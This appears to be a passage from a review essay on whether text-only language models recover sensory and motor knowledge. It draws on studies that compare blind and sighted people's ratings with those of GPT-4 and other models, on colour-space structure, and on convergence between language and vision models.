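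In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. One object in each pair, such as a book of fairy tales, benefits from being colourful, and the other, such as an instruction manual, does not.

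The table's middle column shows the average correlation between the answers of each individual in the first group and the second group's answers. The last column compares average differences within the pairs, such as how many more colours a group gave the fairy tales than the manual.

| Comparison | All objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
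| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Sighted people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Blind people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Hauptman and colleagues argue that blind people infer how colourful something is from its maker's purpose. One blind participant said that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason, but when explaining its answer about a manual, it referred to manuals it had "seen". Such explanations are therefore weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

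It is also unclear whether GPT-4 counts as a text-only model. Hauptman and colleagues used a version that accepts only text and describe it as trained exclusively on text, but other researchers describe GPT-4 as trained on images too.

Blind people differ more clearly from some models when asked the color of bananas. Hauptman and colleagues report that in earlier work, half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, compared with all the sighted participants. They also cite *Learning about color from language* (2025) as evidence that smaller language models sometimes answer "green", following word frequency in a way that blind people do not.

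### Comparing ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people across a much wider range of words. They used two existing sets of human ratings, covering 18 features. Seven features, such as how pleasant, exciting or large something is, are not tied to a particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concern movements of body parts. For example, the ratings cover how much people experience a flower by smelling it and how much they experience it through actions of the torso.

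Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which were trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which they class as trained on images as well. When asked how they experienced things, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how "human beings" experience things.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how far a model's agreement with individual people fell short of those people's agreement with one another. Zero means the model agreed with a person as well as another person did, and a negative number means it agreed better.

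| Feature | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | −0.61 | −0.17 | −0.79 | −0.49 |
| Size | −0.30 | 0.50 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| Vision | 1.44 | 2.10 | −0.47 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | 3.98 | −0.43 | 3.84 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 4.85 | 0.30 | 4.22 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 5.46 | 0.05 | 5.03 |
| Hand and arm | 1.16 | 2.19 | −0.40 | 1.85 |
| Foot and leg | 1.11 | 2.28 | 0.18 | 2.16 |

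Both text-only models matched people well on pleasantness but poorly on the senses and movement. GPT-3.5 also did well on size, a physical property that Xu and colleagues class as non-sensory. This agrees with the finding that word vectors contain a good deal of information about size.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' agreement with people declines from non-sensory features to the senses and is lowest for movement. However, whether the senses or movement ranks lowest depends on the measure. In the table, the text-only models fell furthest behind people on taste and smell, but the order was different when the researchers compared how words relate to each other across several features at once.

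### Measuring similarity by distances

Xu and colleagues made that comparison with representational similarity analysis, which researchers also use on models' internal vectors. It compares the distances between items in one system with the distances between the same items in another, so it works even if the two systems represent the items with different values or a different number of dimensions.

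Suppose a person rates the role of taste, smell and touch as 5, 3 and 1 for pasta, 5, 2 and 1 for noodles, and 0, 5 and 3 for roses. A model gives 4, 2 and 0 for pasta, 4, 2 and 1 for noodles, and 1, 4 and 1 for roses. The distance between two words is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their ratings.

| Pair | Person's distance | Model's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.0 | 1.0 |
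| Pasta and roses | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Noodles and roses | 6.2 | 3.6 |

Both systems put pasta close to noodles and far from roses, but they rank the distances of the last two pairs in opposite orders. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.5. Thousands of words form millions of pairs, and the correlation across those pairs summarises how similarly the two systems arrange the words.

By this measure, the two OpenAI models did almost as well on the senses as on non-sensory features, with correlations only about 0.02 apart. They did about 0.2 worse on movement. The two Google models' correlations were more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement than for non-sensory features, and the senses and movement did not differ significantly. The models clearly matched people best on non-sensory features, but the evidence for a steady decline from the senses to movement is weaker.

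Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about movements, or that understanding movement depends more on having a body. The task may also be part of the problem, since a model can correctly predict that a glass breaks when it hits the floor and still estimate incorrectly how much people use their torso to experience a glass.

Training can reduce the gap between a model and people, even if the model has no body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings. The extra training might have taught the model how to use the rating scale, or helped it use knowledge it already had.

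### Whether images explain GPT-4's better ratings

GPT-4 matched people much better than GPT-3.5 did. To see whether images were responsible, Xu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had improved most on those of the 18 features that were most closely related to vision in people's ratings. In those ratings, things that are easy to imagine tend to score high for vision, but taste is almost unrelated to it. The strength of a feature's link to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2.

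This pattern fits the idea that images help, but the paired models also differ in other ways. In the individual comparisons, GPT-4 also nearly matched people on taste and smell, which photographs don't show. Gemini's results were much closer to PaLM 2's than to GPT-4's, even for vision.

Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a more recent model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which they take as further evidence that models still have trouble with the senses and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so its result also suggests that a model can match GPT-4 on these ratings without images. The test is imperfect because DeepSeek-V3 may have learned partly from text written by other models.

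### How models arrange colour words

Colour scientists place colours in spaces where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look, so red is closer to orange than to green. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied whether language models arrange colour words in a similar way. Hauptman and colleagues cite this and later studies as evidence that models trained only on text can reconstruct the similarities between colours.

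Abdou and colleagues consider a complete match unlikely, because people's use of colour words depends on many things besides perception, such as idioms and political slogans. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024) reports that GPT-4 sorted the same numerical colour codes into different categories in Russian and English.

Studies of blind people provide some independent evidence that language can convey how colours relate to one another. Van Paridon and colleagues describe earlier studies in which some blind people rated the similarity of colours accurately enough for researchers to reconstruct something like a colour wheel. This fits Piantadosi and Hill's view that text can reveal the relations among concepts.

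Tests of colour space measure how well a model captures the relations between colours, while tests such as CoDa measure how well it links objects with their colours. These are different kinds of knowledge, since a model could place yellow correctly between orange and green and still link bananas with green.

### Whether language and vision models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as language models and vision models get larger, the distances they assign between items become more alike. They suggest that both are moving towards the same statistical model of reality, an idea they named after Plato's theory of an ideal reality behind appearances.

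Researchers can compare the two kinds of model by giving a vision model a set of photographs and a language model their captions. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) explains that the models count as similar if the language model tends to represent two captions similarly when the vision model represents their pictures similarly.

A vision model and a language model can have a highly significant similarity and still differ on most of an item's nearest neighbours. Suppose there are 1,000 captioned photographs, and we take one of a dog on a beach. We find the ten photographs closest to it in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. If the models were unrelated, the two lists would have about 0.1 items in common on average. If they have three in common, that is 30 times the level expected by chance, but the other seven neighbours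 in each list still differ.

Using captions also limits what such a comparison can reveal about reporting bias. If a caption mentions a bowl of bananas but not their colour, the language model can place it near other captions about fruit without using information about colour. The caption's neighbours could still match the photograph's neighbours in the vision model, because the caption names the objects in the photograph.

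*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the convergence of language models to shared designs and similar training text, and rejects the idea that it is evidence of a common model of reality. The paper compares models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and finds that they agree mainly in how they process their input. They agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Models with random parameters also showed some similarity, which must come from their design because they had learned nothing.

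This is a good reason not to treat similar representations as a sign of understanding. It is a weaker objection to Huh and colleagues' comparison of text with images, because it comes from a paper that compared language models only with each other. Similar training text can't directly explain why a language model resembles a model trained on photographs alone. The resemblance may also arise because people tend to write about and photograph many of the same things.

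### Visual abilities that come from text

If text gives a language model some of the same structure that images give a vision model, connecting the two should be fairly easy. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment that tested this. The researchers left a language model and a vision model unchanged and trained only a linear map, a simple formula that turns the vision model's vectors into vectors the language model can accept. The combined system could then describe images and answer questions about them.

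A linear map can stretch, rotate and combine vectors, but it can't carry out complicated reasoning about what they represent, so most of the ability must have come from the two original models. But the vision model recognised what was in the picture, and training the map taught the system which visual vectors go with which words. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the language model encoded what anything looked like.

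Han and colleagues examined which text prepares a language model to learn to use images. In more than 100 controlled experiments, they varied the text used to train models, then trained the models further with images. They call the abilities that carry over from text "visual priors" and divide them into perception and reasoning.

The two abilities depend on different sources and change differently as models grow. Visual reasoning comes mostly from text about reasoning, such as computer code, mathematics and academic writing, and keeps improving as models train on more of this text. The researchers used this finding to choose a mix of text for training on a trillion tokens.

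Han and colleagues' experiments support the claim that text can teach skills useful for vision, but they are weaker evidence that text supplies the visual facts people leave out of their writing. Code seldom describes the colour of fruit, so a model that reasons better about pictures after training on code may have improved at following several steps or keeping track of relations, which helps with many other subjects too, without learning more about how objects look.

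### Similar structure and the use of knowledge

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) gives a reason to compare models with and without grounding: if their representations don't measurably differ, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question under study. But the result depends on what researchers measure, and high overall similarity can hide large errors about particular things.

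A model's rank correlation with people can be close to 1 even if it misplaces a word. A hundred words form 4,950 pairs, so if the model arranges 99 of the words exactly as people do but puts "banana" in the wrong place, only 99 pairs, or 2%, are affected. A researcher would learn more about how the model handles "banana" by asking it about bananas directly.

Having information is also different from using it, in people as well as in language models. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Similarly, the distances a researcher calculates between a language model's internal vectors might match people's judgments perfectly even if later stages of the model did not use the relevant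 differences to choose a word.

One way to test whether a model uses an internal vector is to change the vector and see whether the output changes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) takes this approach. For each word, it finds the direction in a model's internal vectors that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. It then uses some of the words to fit a rotation that aligns these directions in one model with those in another. The rotation also approximately aligned the directions for the remaining words, including between language models and vision models.

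The researchers then took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's representation of one region of an image. This changed which object the vision-language model identified, but only in that region. The effect is stronger evidence that the two models' representations correspond than similar distances between vectors alone.

But the vision-language model could already connect its visual vectors with words, so the added vector only had to indicate which object to name. Adding the text-only model's vector for "banana" could make it report a banana without carrying any information about the fruit's colour.
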